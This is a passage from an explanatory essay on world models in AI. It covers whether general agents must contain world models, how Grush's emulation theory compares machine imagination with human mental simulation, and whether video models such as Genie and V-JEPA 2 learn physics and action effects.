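Replanning shortens how long each mistake lasts, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. If the 99% model makes ten predictions of five steps each, the chance that all ten are correct is still about 61%. In one unbroken 50-step prediction, the predicted state is wrong for about 11 steps on average, compared with about 1.5 if a real observation resets it every five steps. Suppose a delivery robot predicts that a person in a corridor will keep walking, and the person stops. A robot that follows its original plan may drive into them, but one that looks again a fraction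 of a second later can replan from what it sees and go around. The second robot may still plan 50 steps ahead, but it discards the least reliable part of the plan before acting on it.

Allen's third layer did something similar when it tracked the robot's actual movement and corrected its heading. Unlike Allen, an agent that replans also compares possible futures before it moves.

Frequent observation corrects the agent's estimate of the current state, but not the rule behind a wrong prediction. If a model predicts that a door opens when the robot pushes it, but the door has to be pulled, the robot may look, replan and push again indefinitely. Correcting the rule requires further training on what happened, as in DreamerV3's cycle. Replanning also comes too late if one of the few actions between observations is irreversible, such as rolling off the stairs.

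### Does a general agent need a model?

In 1990, Brooks doubted that a theory would soon settle which way of organising an intelligent system was better. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove a theorem on part of that question: whether an agent could become broadly competent without learning how its environment works. They read Brooks as claiming that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that don't learn this, through their interaction with the world.

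Their environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent always sees the complete current state, can get from any state to any other, and can choose from at least two actions. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The agent is a policy that receives a goal as well as its history of observations, and it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Goals consist of steps that the agent must complete now, next or eventually, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer". Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. An agent with δ of 0.1 achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. They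 prove that anyone who can query such a policy can work out an estimate p̂ of each probability, with an error of at most:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its success rate on long enough goals is reasonably close to the best possible.

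The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door closes by itself and opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can step left and push the door ten times, succeeding if it opens at most k times, or step right and push ten times, succeeding if it opens more than k times. The agent's first step shows which alternative it is pursuing.

When k is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so the best choice is to step right. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so the best choice is to step left. The agent switches at 7, and the procedure subtracts a half and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the switch would come at 70, for an estimate of 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent.

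Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure for recovering a model from an agent's choices, using an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 100, the recovered model's average error fell from 0.156 to 0.032 as the agents' training data grew from 500 steps to 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents were built to choose their actions using a learned model, so the experiment does not show that agents trained without a model acquire one.

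### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not apply to agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities of outcomes. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that can be the same action whether it works 20% or 90% of the time. This supports Brooks's view of reflexes such as moving away from an obstacle. Agents also have little reason to learn about rare events, because the error the theorem allows can be large compared with a small probability. An agent could satisfy the theorem with a model that is nearly useless for broken traffic lights.

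The assumption that the agent sees everything matters more here. It gives the agent perfect, up-to-date information at every step, which is what Brooks wanted from the world. Even with this information, the agent has to know what its actions would lead to. The theorem therefore doesn't challenge his argument about stale descriptions. It contradicts only the broader claim that general intelligence needs no knowledge of how the world behaves.

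*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The extended proof requires the agent to achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because an agent could achieve half by tossing a coin to choose between the alternatives, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

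Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension has an odd consequence. The extension applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The best strategy for the goals in this proof is to move mostly at random after the first step, and only the choice of which alternative to attempt requires knowledge. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the hidden state, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

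The goals are also peculiar. An agent that can reliably say whether a door is more likely to open at most seven times or more than seven already has most of the information that the theorem extracts. It isn't obvious that a robot that can cook, clean and find its way around a building must have that information too. Richens and colleagues expect many other sets of tasks to yield similar results, but they have not identified which everyday tasks would be enough.

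### Behaviour and inner pictures

The practical record is also mixed. Richens and colleagues write that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely borne out Brooks's view. Their examples include Gato, a single DeepMind network that learned to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. But DreamerV3 found diamonds in *Minecraft* when model-free algorithms with the same amount of experience did not. This is evidence that an explicit model can make learning more efficient, but not that a capable agent needs one.

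Richens and colleagues reply that successful model-free agents may have learned models implicitly. A defender of Brooks can accept this and point out that the agent need not consult the model that others recover from its behaviour. An agent could in principle be an enormous table that lists an action for every combination of history and goal. If its entries were good enough, the either-or questions would recover an accurate model from it, even though the agent only looks up actions and never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues concede this, and claim only that the policy encodes the model. They make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows.

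Their result still establishes more than earlier theorems did. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem, often summarised as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under this theorem, a policy that always takes the same action would count as a model. Their own theorem requires the recovered probabilities to match the real environment.

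To tell whether an agent uses its model, researchers have to look inside the agent. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, train a second network to read a feature of the world, such as the position of pieces on a game board, from the first network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the agent acts as if the board had changed. Some researchers have used this method to find signs of planning in model-free agents. Richens and colleagues warn that the method may be circular, because it assumes that the agent would respond sensibly to such a change, which comes close to assuming that the agent has a model. Enactivists have simulated agents that solve tasks without any explicit model.

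The slogan is defensible only as a rule about when to trust a model. When an agent can easily observe something, looking again is better than relying on an old description or a long prediction. The world can't replace a model when the agent must choose between actions that it can't safely try, and a broadly capable agent needs at least the information that such a model would contain. Whether it has to store that information as a separate model remains open. An engineer can follow this rule and want an agent to have contact with the real world without accepting that such contact is part of thinking itself.

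## Is a machine's imagined future like human mental simulation?

People also have to choose between actions that they can't safely try. To explain how they do it, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the nervous system contains working models of the outside world. An engineer, for example, works out whether a bridge will hold before building it. On Craik's account, her mind translates the situation into symbols, reasons from them to other symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction or an action. *What are mental models?* recounts that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had described something similar in 1896, when he wrote of reasoning as mental experiments on a diagram.

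For Craik, a model was a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in whatever respects matter at the time. It need not look like that process. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, used pulleys on levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies and give the height of the tide. MuZero's hidden states, which don't have to resemble the game board, are models in this sense. Craik expected every model to fail somewhere, because it differs from its original. He also thought that brains were unusually flexible modellers, since they only have to produce patterns of excitation, whereas real bricks eventually fall down when piled up. But a model without physical limits can also represent events that never happen, such as the vanishing fireballs that Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* agent exploited.

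Craik described an organism's model of external reality "and of its own possible actions". He left open how a brain would build such a model or keep it accurate.

### An emulator of the body

*The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) proposes a mechanism for mental simulation. The philosopher Rick Grush starts with the problem that feedback from a moving arm reaches the brain late. Engineers handle such delays with a forward model, which predicts what a command will do. Grush calls this model an emulator. In his account, whenever the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to the emulator, which predicts how the arm will move and how the movement will feel. The emulator has to keep learning because limbs grow and muscles strengthen.

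The senses correct the emulator's predictions. To describe how, Grush uses the Kalman filter, a method for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements. His example is a ship's crew that combines a predicted position with imprecise bearings on landmarks. Reduced to one number, the method has two steps:

prediction = last estimate + expected movement

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

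K is the Kalman gain, which sets how much of the difference between the predicted and measured positions to correct. Suppose the crew last placed the ship 8 km along its route and expects the engine to have moved it 2 km since. The predicted position is 10 km, but the bearings indicate 14 km. With a gain of 0.25, the new estimate is 10 + 0.25 × 4, or 11 km.

The gain depends on how reliable the prediction and the measurement are. If the prediction's variance, its average squared error, is 1 and the measurement's is 3, the best gain is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. The gain should fall when fog makes the bearings less reliable and rise when unpredictable currents make the prediction less reliable. Grush doesn't claim that brains calculate the best gain, and real navigators don't calculate it either.

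With a gain of 1, the crew relies entirely on its instruments, much as Brooks wanted robots to rely on their sensors, and the estimate jumps to 14. With a gain of 0, the emulator runs alone. The estimate stays at 10, and if the engine keeps running, the next two estimates are 12 and 14, whatever the bearings show. According to Grush, when a person imagines lifting an arm, the brain sets the gain to 0 and stops the command from moving the muscles, but the efference copy still drives the emulator, which produces mock sensations of the arm rising.

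When Dreamer starts imagining, it switches from its encoder to its dynamics predictor, which is like setting the gain to zero. While it acts, it has no explicit gain, because the encoder learns how much weight to give the current frame.

Grush describes a much older machine of this kind, a robot called Murphy that Bartlett Mel reported in 1988. Murphy had an arm with three joints and a camera that fed a grid of 64 by 64 units. Murphy first reached for targets by trial and error, backing up whenever an obstacle blocked the way. Meanwhile, each unit learned to predict its next input from its neighbours and the motor command. Murphy could then disconnect its arm and camera, move the picture of the arm around on the grid until it found a clear path, and carry out the solution in a single attempt. Like MuZero, it searched for a plan inside a learned model before acting.

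### Imagining without an emulator

Grush attributes to the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod and others the view that motor imagery is simply the motor system running while disconnected from the muscles, with no emulator needed. He compares this to a pilot who moves her hands and feet with neither an aircraft nor a flight simulator around her. She would have no way to know where her movements would have taken the plane. A motor command also differs from the sensation it produces. Mentally twisting a "b" and a "d" presumably takes the same command, but the resulting images differ.

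Germund Hesslow's simulation hypothesis is harder to dismiss. *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour* quotes his claim that "thinking consists of simulated interaction with the environment". Hesslow holds that the brain does this by reactivating its ordinary motor and sensory systems. An imagined action sets off the sensory activity that the real action would have caused, and this can prompt the next imagined action. So Hesslow has an answer to the pilot example. Learned links between action and perception provide the consequences without a separate emulator. Brain scans can't easily decide between the two accounts, since we would expect activity in motor and sensory areas under either one. The accounts are also nearly the same in Murphy, which used one grid for both seeing and imagining.

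In 2004, Van Dartel and colleagues tested whether the ability to simulate helps an agent. Following Randall Beer's advice to ground debates about cognition in minimal models, they simulated a robot that slides along the bottom of a grid 20 columns wide while an object falls diagonally towards it. The robot must catch objects two cells wide and avoid objects four cells wide. Its four sensors detect only whether something is overhead. The experimenters blocked the sensors for a varying number of steps at the end of the fall. In some conditions, the robot's network could feed extra outputs back into its inputs as substitute sensor readings.

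An evolutionary algorithm bred populations of 100 robots for 20,000 generations, using three types of network. Two were feedforward, with no memory of their own. The third was recurrent, so its hidden activity at one step influenced the next. The feedback gave the feedforward robots a small advantage for most lengths of blackout, but gave the recurrent robots none. Van Dartel and colleagues conclude that any internal loop may be enough to cope with missing input, and that Hesslow's hypothesis may be too specific.

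Even the small advantage is weak evidence for simulation. Evolution selected robots for catching and avoiding the right objects, whether or not their substitute readings matched what the sensors would have detected, so the feedback may just have worked as memory. The experiment also didn't test imagination as practice, which is how Dreamer uses it, because these robots only had to get through a few blind steps.

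### Evidence from people

In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan, which Grush treats as a leading example, people moved a hand without seeing it and then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved. The error grew as movements lengthened from half a second to about one second, then shrank for longer movements. The pattern was the same whether an outside force helped the movement, resisted it or was absent. Wolpert and his colleagues argued that a Kalman filter fits these results and that neither the senses nor prediction alone does. Early in a movement, the emulator runs uncorrected and its bias accumulates until feedback arrives and reduces it.

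In a commentary published with Grush's article, Mark Latash and Anatol Feldman deny that this result requires an emulator. They think the brain sets the joint angles at which muscles begin to resist, and the muscles' springiness and reflexes then bring the limb into position. If they are right, the body itself helps control the movement.

In an experiment published in 2002, Eiichi Naito and colleagues vibrated a wrist tendon in ten people 83 times a second, which makes the wrist feel as if it is bending while it stays still. The wrist seemed to bend further when participants imagined bending it in that direction, and less when they imagined the opposite movement. This would be hard to explain if imagery consisted only of motor commands. Still, Opher Donchin and Amir Raz point out that scans of motor imagery don't show compelling activity in the main brain areas for bodily sensation, where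 they would expect mock sensations to appear.

Edward Hubbard and Vilayanur Ramachandran looked for the emulator in the cerebellum, a part of the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. They used an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, perhaps because the brain predicts that the larger one will weigh more. Six healthy people matched a large 300-gram can with a small one that weighed about 151 grams on average. Of seven patients with cerebellar damage, five showed a weaker illusion, although they could still tell weights apart. One woman whose damage affected only her left hand had no illusion in that hand and the full illusion in the other. But two patients had the full illusion, and four of the others matched the can at 175 grams on average, only slightly closer to the true weight than the healthy group. Hubbard and Ramachandran call the results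 inconclusive.

Damage to the cerebellum also doesn't seem to impair imagery itself. Catherine Reed and her colleagues cite work in which patients with a shrunken cerebellum had no particular difficulty imagining movements, while patients with Parkinson's disease did. The case that predictive models help control movement is therefore stronger than the case that they produce imagery. Grush wrote in 2004 that motor control was the only area where researchers had robustly tested his framework.

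### Rollouts and imagery compared

Dreamer and a person may differ in what they model. Grush distinguishes an emulator of sensory input, like Murphy's grid, from an emulator of the objects and surfaces around the organism. Only an emulator of the surroundings can represent a predator hidden behind a rock, because the predator isn't in the image. Dreamer's memory can hold information about things that have left the screen, but training doesn't require it to represent lasting objects. Items in Dreamer 4's imagined inventory sometimes turn into other items. It is also unclear what people model. Valérie Gaveau and her colleagues doubt that people have a single model shared by all the senses, because adaptation in one sense, such as the waterfall illusion in vision, does not transfer to the others.

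Human mental simulation and a machine's world model can also differ in how they represent the agent's own body. Grush's emulator begins as a model of the body, with parts that correspond to variables such as the angle of the elbow. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's *Learning through Simulation* gives an example of what such knowledge can do. Two glasses of equal height, one wide and one thin, contain water to the same level. When asked which spills first if both are tipped at the same rate, people often answer wrongly. If they close their eyes and imagine turning their hands until the water spills, they often correctly choose the wide one. The *Minecraft* agent has no hands to imagine turning, only commands such as "hit", and its model learns what they do to the screen. That may satisfy Craik, who asked only for a model of possible actions. If a Dreamer agent controls a simulated robot and receives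 the robot's joint angles, its model has to predict the body as well, though nothing makes the network separate the body from its surroundings.

People and machines both need outside information to correct what they imagine. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a golfer whose imagined shots always land further left than her real ones. Her imagined swings depend on her current motor model, so she can't discover the bias by imagining more of them, but she can by comparing them with real swings. Dreamer needs new recordings from the game for the same reason.

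Aronowitz and Lombrozo also describe Hallucinated Replay, which Erik Talvitie introduced for reinforcement learning in 2014. Suppose a model predicts that an action leads to state A, but it actually leads to B, and the next action leads to C. Ordinary training corrects the first prediction and teaches the model that B leads to C. Hallucinated Replay also teaches it to predict C from A, the state it imagined. The model learns to recover from its own errors, even when they produce impossible states, so an early error need not ruin the rest of a rollout.

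If Grush is right, people use one mechanism to steer movements, interpret what they see and try out plans. Dreamer's world model also interprets observations, but the agent imagines only during training, so its rollouts are more like an athlete's mental practice than like deliberating over a choice. Imagined movements take people about as long as real ones, and the speed at which they can no longer keep up with a finger-tapping task is the same in imagination as in reality. The speed of a rollout isn't tied to the speed of a body in this way. Donchin and Raz doubt that a brain would use one model for everything, because they argue that steering a movement requires a fast prediction that can be rough, while imagery requires an accurate one that can be slow.

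The largest difference is that human simulation can involve felt bodily states. Grush extends his theory to the neurologist Antonio Damasio's proposal that parts of the brain learn to mimic the reactions of the internal organs, so that considering an action can produce a trace of the dread or relief that would follow it. Grush presents this extension as speculation, but he cites evidence that imagining effort can raise heart rate and metabolic activity. Dreamer's closest equivalents are the reward predictor and the critic, which attach numbers to imagined states. Those numbers influence what the agent learns, as dread may influence what a person decides, but they do not predict any change in the agent's own condition, because the reward is a score defined by the agent's designers.

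### Built from the body or free of the world

People have drawn two opposite conclusions about embodiment from Grush's theory. One is that offline thought is built from embodied skill, since a person learns the emulator by moving and drives it with the commands that would move the body. Natika Newton, a philosopher who supports an enactive approach, welcomes the theory for this reason. She defines representation as a way of performing a goal-directed activity that lets one rehearse and improve it before reaching the goal, so representing something does not require a picture of it stored in the head. Dreamer's rollouts might meet her definition if pursuing a reward set by someone else counts as goal-directed activity.

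The other conclusion is that a brain can do without the world, at least for a while. Grush holds that the brain's model of its surroundings is always running, probably even in dreams, and that the senses only constrain it. He describes perception as "a controlled hallucination process". If that is right, a world model running without sensory input already has the main ingredient of perception, and a body may be only one way to acquire that ingredient.

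Phantom limbs, which some people still feel after an amputation, offer some support to each side. Many patients whose limb was not paralysed before the amputation can move the phantom at will, which suggests that the emulator can outlast the limb. Patients whose limb was paralysed beforehand often can't. Grush's explanation is that their emulator had learned, from a limb that never responded, that commands have no effect, though he acknowledges that the pattern has exceptions. If he is right, the body shapes what a person can imagine but need not be present when the person imagines it. Someone who thinks of the body as a cause of cognition can accept this easily. Someone who thinks of it as a part of cognition has to say that the part is the living body as a whole, including the brain that keeps the emulator running.

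Dreamer 4 does not fit either conclusion neatly. It learned its model from recordings of contractors playing *Minecraft*, so the embodied skill in its data came from the contractors.

Other commentators reject the choice. J. Scott Jordan objects that Grush first separates the organism from its environment and then has to explain how one builds a model of the other. He proposes that a nervous system controls the effects of its activity and already embodies the regularities of its surroundings. Eric Charles, drawing on James Gibson's work on perception, gives the example of someone reaching for a glass on a boat as a wave lifts the deck. Grush would count the wave as noise, but the person's feet and inner ear detect it in time for the person to adjust the reach. Charles adds that spinal reflexes, hormones and tired muscles also change what people do. An emulation theorist can treat the signals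 from the feet and inner ear as extra measurements for the filter. Hormones and tired muscles are harder to fit in, because they alter behaviour without first passing through the brain's estimates.

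## Can a model learn by watching video what animals learn by acting?

Dreamer 4 learned *Minecraft* from recordings that included the contractors' key presses and mouse movements. Most video has no such record. A cooking clip shows a pan tipping and the sauce running to one side, but it doesn't record what the cook's arm did. If a model could learn from ordinary video how actions change the world, it could draw on far more experience than robots have ever collected, and it would need a sensorimotor loop less than embodiment theorists suppose.

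### Seeing and doing

The objection to learning from video is that watching teaches which events follow others but not, as acting does, what one's own actions cause. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out both sides in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* Supporters think predicting the next frame forces a model to learn physics, because it can't predict well without learning that things fall down and juice changes the colour of water. Sceptics answer that a model that never intervenes can hardly tell correlation from causation, and that it can produce realistic video by reproducing common patterns.

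Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and the people of a town open umbrellas on every rainy day and on no dry day. A model that watches videos of the town will learn that streets with open umbrellas are always wet, and this will help it predict the next frame. But someone who opens an umbrella on days chosen at random will find the street wet only three times in ten. Statisticians write the difference like this:

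P(wet ∣ umbrella) = 1, but P(wet ∣ do(umbrella)) = 0.3

The "do" means someone intervened to open the umbrella, whatever the weather. An agent choosing what to do needs the probability with the "do" in it. Observers can sometimes work out that probability without acting. If the videos show the sky, a model may learn that clouds come before both the umbrellas and the wet street. But no amount of footage from this town shows an open umbrella on a dry day.

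Held and Hein's 1963 carousel experiment, which paired active kittens with passive ones, suggests that animals learn things by acting that they don't learn by watching. Held and Hein raised the kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours of light a day on the carousel. When they later lowered the kittens towards a surface, the active ones stretched their paws to meet it and the passive ones did not. The passive kittens also failed to avoid an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. They could see and move their legs, but on the carousel moving their legs had never changed what they saw. After two days of walking about freely in the light, they behaved normally. So kittens that already had plenty of practice at seeing, and at moving in the dark, needed only a short time to connect the two.

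### How Genie infers actions

Genie, a Google DeepMind system, was an early attempt to learn controls from video alone. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained it on 30,000 hours of internet recordings of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. The recordings didn't include the players' button presses.

Genie has three networks. The first compresses each frame into a set of codes. The second, the latent action model, infers what action occurred between one frame and the next. The third, the dynamics model, predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the inferred action.

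The latent action model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change by choosing one of only eight codes. The decoder receives the frames so far and the chosen code, and is trained to reproduce the next frame. Because the decoder isn't given the next frame, training pushes the encoder to put the most useful information about the change into the code. In a platform game, that is usually what the character did.

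To play, a person supplies a starting picture and chooses the codes themselves, and the dynamics model generates a new frame after each choice. The codes have no labels, so the player has to find out which one makes the character jump. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller, and report that each code keeps the same meaning from scene to scene. They also trained a version on videos of robot arms, without using the recorded commands, and found codes that moved the arm down, up and left.

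*Genie* tested whether its action codes were useful to an agent by using them to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a game the model had almost certainly never seen. A policy learned to predict the expert's code from the screen, and a small set of the expert's real button presses was used to translate codes into buttons. With only 200 of these samples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions throughout. *VideoWorld* (2025) describes related systems, including LAPA, which uses inferred actions to pretrain models that control robots.

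The codes describe changes in the picture, whatever caused them. If an enemy knocks the character backwards, the encoder assigns a code to that too. This does little harm in platform games, where the player causes most of what happens on screen. In a video of a street, the largest change may be a passing bus. A model trained this way on video of the umbrella town might learn a code that opens the umbrellas and wets the street, and present it to the user as an action.

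### Genie 3 and its limits

The 2024 Genie generated about one frame a second and could use only the last 16 frames. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a successor that generates 24 frames a second from a text description, at much higher resolution. Its scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and it can reproduce details of a place that went out of view up to a minute earlier. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, one of the researchers explains that no game engine runs in the background. If a user bumps into a ball, the ball rolls because the model has learned to generate video in which that happens.

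Google DeepMind lists several limitations:

- An agent can directly perform only a narrow range of actions, mostly navigation. Users can type a request to change the weather or add a character, but these changes aren't necessarily something the agent does.
- The model has difficulty with several independent agents interacting in one scene.
- It can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.
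- Legible text often appears only if the user's description includes it.
- An interaction lasts a few minutes, not hours.

*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a prototype based on Genie 3 for paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026. The prototype stopped each scene after 60 seconds, sometimes responded slowly to the controls, and lacked the typed events, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds*. Google later announced an extension to real locations, based on its Street View photographs, as heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports.

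Genie 3's narrow range of actions matters most here. A user can walk through a kitchen it generates but can't turn a stiff lid or feel whether a pan is hot, because it doesn't offer the necessary controls or sensory feedback. Its developers hope to train agents in such scenes and have tried this with SIMA, an agent for 3D virtual settings.

### Predicting without drawing the picture

Genie generates every pixel, whereas V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a video. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage of not generating pixels with the example of a field of grass. A model that generates pixels has to choose a position for every blade, even though nobody could predict it. One that predicts abstract features can ignore the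 blades and concentrate on, for example, the path of a ball.

In training, a program hides patches of a video clip. An encoder E turns the visible patches, x, into lists of numbers, and a predictor P guesses the numbers that would describe the hidden patches. A second encoder, Ē, sees the whole clip, y, and supplies the right answers for the hidden patches. The training reduces the difference:

error = ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

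The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Like DreamerV3's encoder, this one could make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same description. To prevent this, Ē is a running average of E's past versions, so it changes slowly, and the error never adjusts it directly.

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet. They accept a version of the sceptics' point, writing that the model's predictions "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions". They therefore added a second stage, in which they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm operated remotely by people. Each recorded action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper's position, angle and opening changed between frames a quarter of a second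 apart. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards or task descriptions.

A person tells the robot what to do by giving it a photograph of the desired result. A planning program tries out possible movements in the model and compares each predicted outcome with the encoded photograph. It then tries new movements similar to the best ones, repeating this process ten times. The system replans after every movement, a method called model predictive control. Each movement is at most about 13 cm and takes 16 seconds to plan.

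Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded behaviour. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings, and they then trained it further on the full dataset that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
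|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The success rate was higher for picking up and placing a cup than for grasping one, but 20 trials give only a rough estimate. In the pick-and-place tasks, a person also helped by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination.

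In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tested Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and adapted to the same robot recordings. It reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Generating video is slow, so each movement took four minutes even though the planner considered only a tenth as many options. The comparison therefore favours abstract prediction partly because it takes less computation. It also suggests that training on more hours of video is not enough to make a model better for control.

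### Tests of physical understanding

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ to test what video models learn about physics. They filmed each of 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice from three angles, making 396 videos. A model receives either a still image or up to three seconds of video, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds. A program then compares the generated video with the real one.

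Three of the four measures compare movement in the real and generated videos, and the fourth compares their pixels. The simplest movement measure divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where at least one does. If the movements each cover 100 squares of the frame and 50 of those squares overlap, the score is 50 / 150, or 33%. Of the other two movement measures, one also accounts for when movement occurs and the other for how much. Scores are scaled so that a second filming of the same experiment gets 100%. In January 2025, the best model scored 29.5%, and how realistic a model's videos looked had no relation to its score.

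Scores on the original test have since roughly doubled. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 62.0% for a generator that continues a video clip. The method uses V-JEPA 2 to judge how plausible candidate videos are and steers the generator towards the more plausible ones. Neither model needed action data for this, so the sceptics are wrong if they mean that watching video can't teach any physics.

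*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that the original score partly measured things other than physical understanding. Of the 198 text descriptions, 69 were unclear, and 59 of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Given one original description, a generator added a hand touching a duck that was supposed to sit still. After corrections, six newer models continuing a still image scored between 25 and 35. A single run of OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025, but the same test gave 15.7 in April 2026. A hosted model's score may therefore not apply to the model people use a few months later.

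*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) reports the highest scores on the corrected test, 43.6 from a still image and 45.1 from a clip, for a model with 16 billion parameters. Without expanded text descriptions, the model's still-image score was 36.0, so the wording accounts for 7.6 points. The model scored 60.7 for where movement happens but 33.6 when the timing had to be right too. The test can also understate a model's ability, because a model loses points for a physically possible outcome that differs from the one on film.

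Another test is adapted from developmental psychology. Infants look longer at events that seem impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and researchers can run a similar test on a model by comparing its prediction errors on possible and impossible versions of a clip. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, this way. Its error was usually larger for the impossible clip, while models that predict pixels did little better than chance. This is good evidence that a model can learn from watching video to predict that objects persist, but a model could pass these tests without knowing how to pick an object up.

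A model can also predict well without learning the law behind what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer on the planets' coordinates. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance:

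F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant. If the model had learned something like this law from the orbits, it should have been able to work out the remaining forces from a few examples. Its predictions were poor, and when Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsensical laws that changed with the data. They conclude that the model had learned a collection of shortcuts.

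A supporter of learning by prediction can point out that Kepler also predicted orbits without a law of gravity, and that a cat doesn't need one to land on a fence. But shortcuts are likely to fail when an agent does something the recordings don't cover, such as moving a planet or putting a brick in a box that has always been empty. The experiment used coordinates rather than video, and it had no comparison model that could push the planets around, so it can't show that acting would have helped.

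*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests 30 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on the effects of actions. Its 8,972 questions come from simulated household activities seen through a robot's camera. In one type of question, the model sees a starting picture and an ordered list of actions, such as grasping a drill with the right hand, and has to put shuffled pictures of the results in order. In the other type, it sees the pictures in order and has to put the actions in order.

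On three-step sequences, GPT-5 ordered 85% of neighbouring pairs correctly when predicting results and 86% when inferring actions, against 94% and 92% for people. On ten-step sequences, its scores fell to 47% and 55%, while people stayed at 95% and 96%. Models were consistently better at inferring which action had happened than at predicting what an action would do. They were also better with right-handed actions than left-handed ones, and GPT-5 mini did much worse when the camera's view was unlike that of a human eye. One would expect both biases from models that learned from pictures taken by and of people.

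More capable models have come out since, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. The comparison also doesn't show why people do better. Decades of acting in kitchens may help them, but they may also just be better at keeping track of ten pictures. Held and Hein could separate the effects of seeing and acting because their paired kittens had nearly the same view. None of these tests compares two models in that way.

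### What a little action data adds

V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 16,000 hours of plain video for every hour of robot recordings. The robot recordings let a planner predict what would happen if the gripper moved left, which the model could not do after a million hours of video alone. Genie's 200 samples of real button presses had a similar effect on a smaller scale. In both cases, the model learned to represent scenes and changes from passive video, and a small amount of action data connected these to an agent's possible actions. This resembles the passive kittens' quick recovery, although a kitten has to learn to use its whole body and the robot only had to move a gripper.

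It is less clear how much the million hours of internet video contributed. Octo learned from much more robot data and did worse, which suggests that the video helped, but the gap could also arise because V-JEPA 2's system plans while Octo copies behaviour. A cleaner test would train the same predictor on the same 62 hours of robot data, using an encoder not trained on the internet videos.

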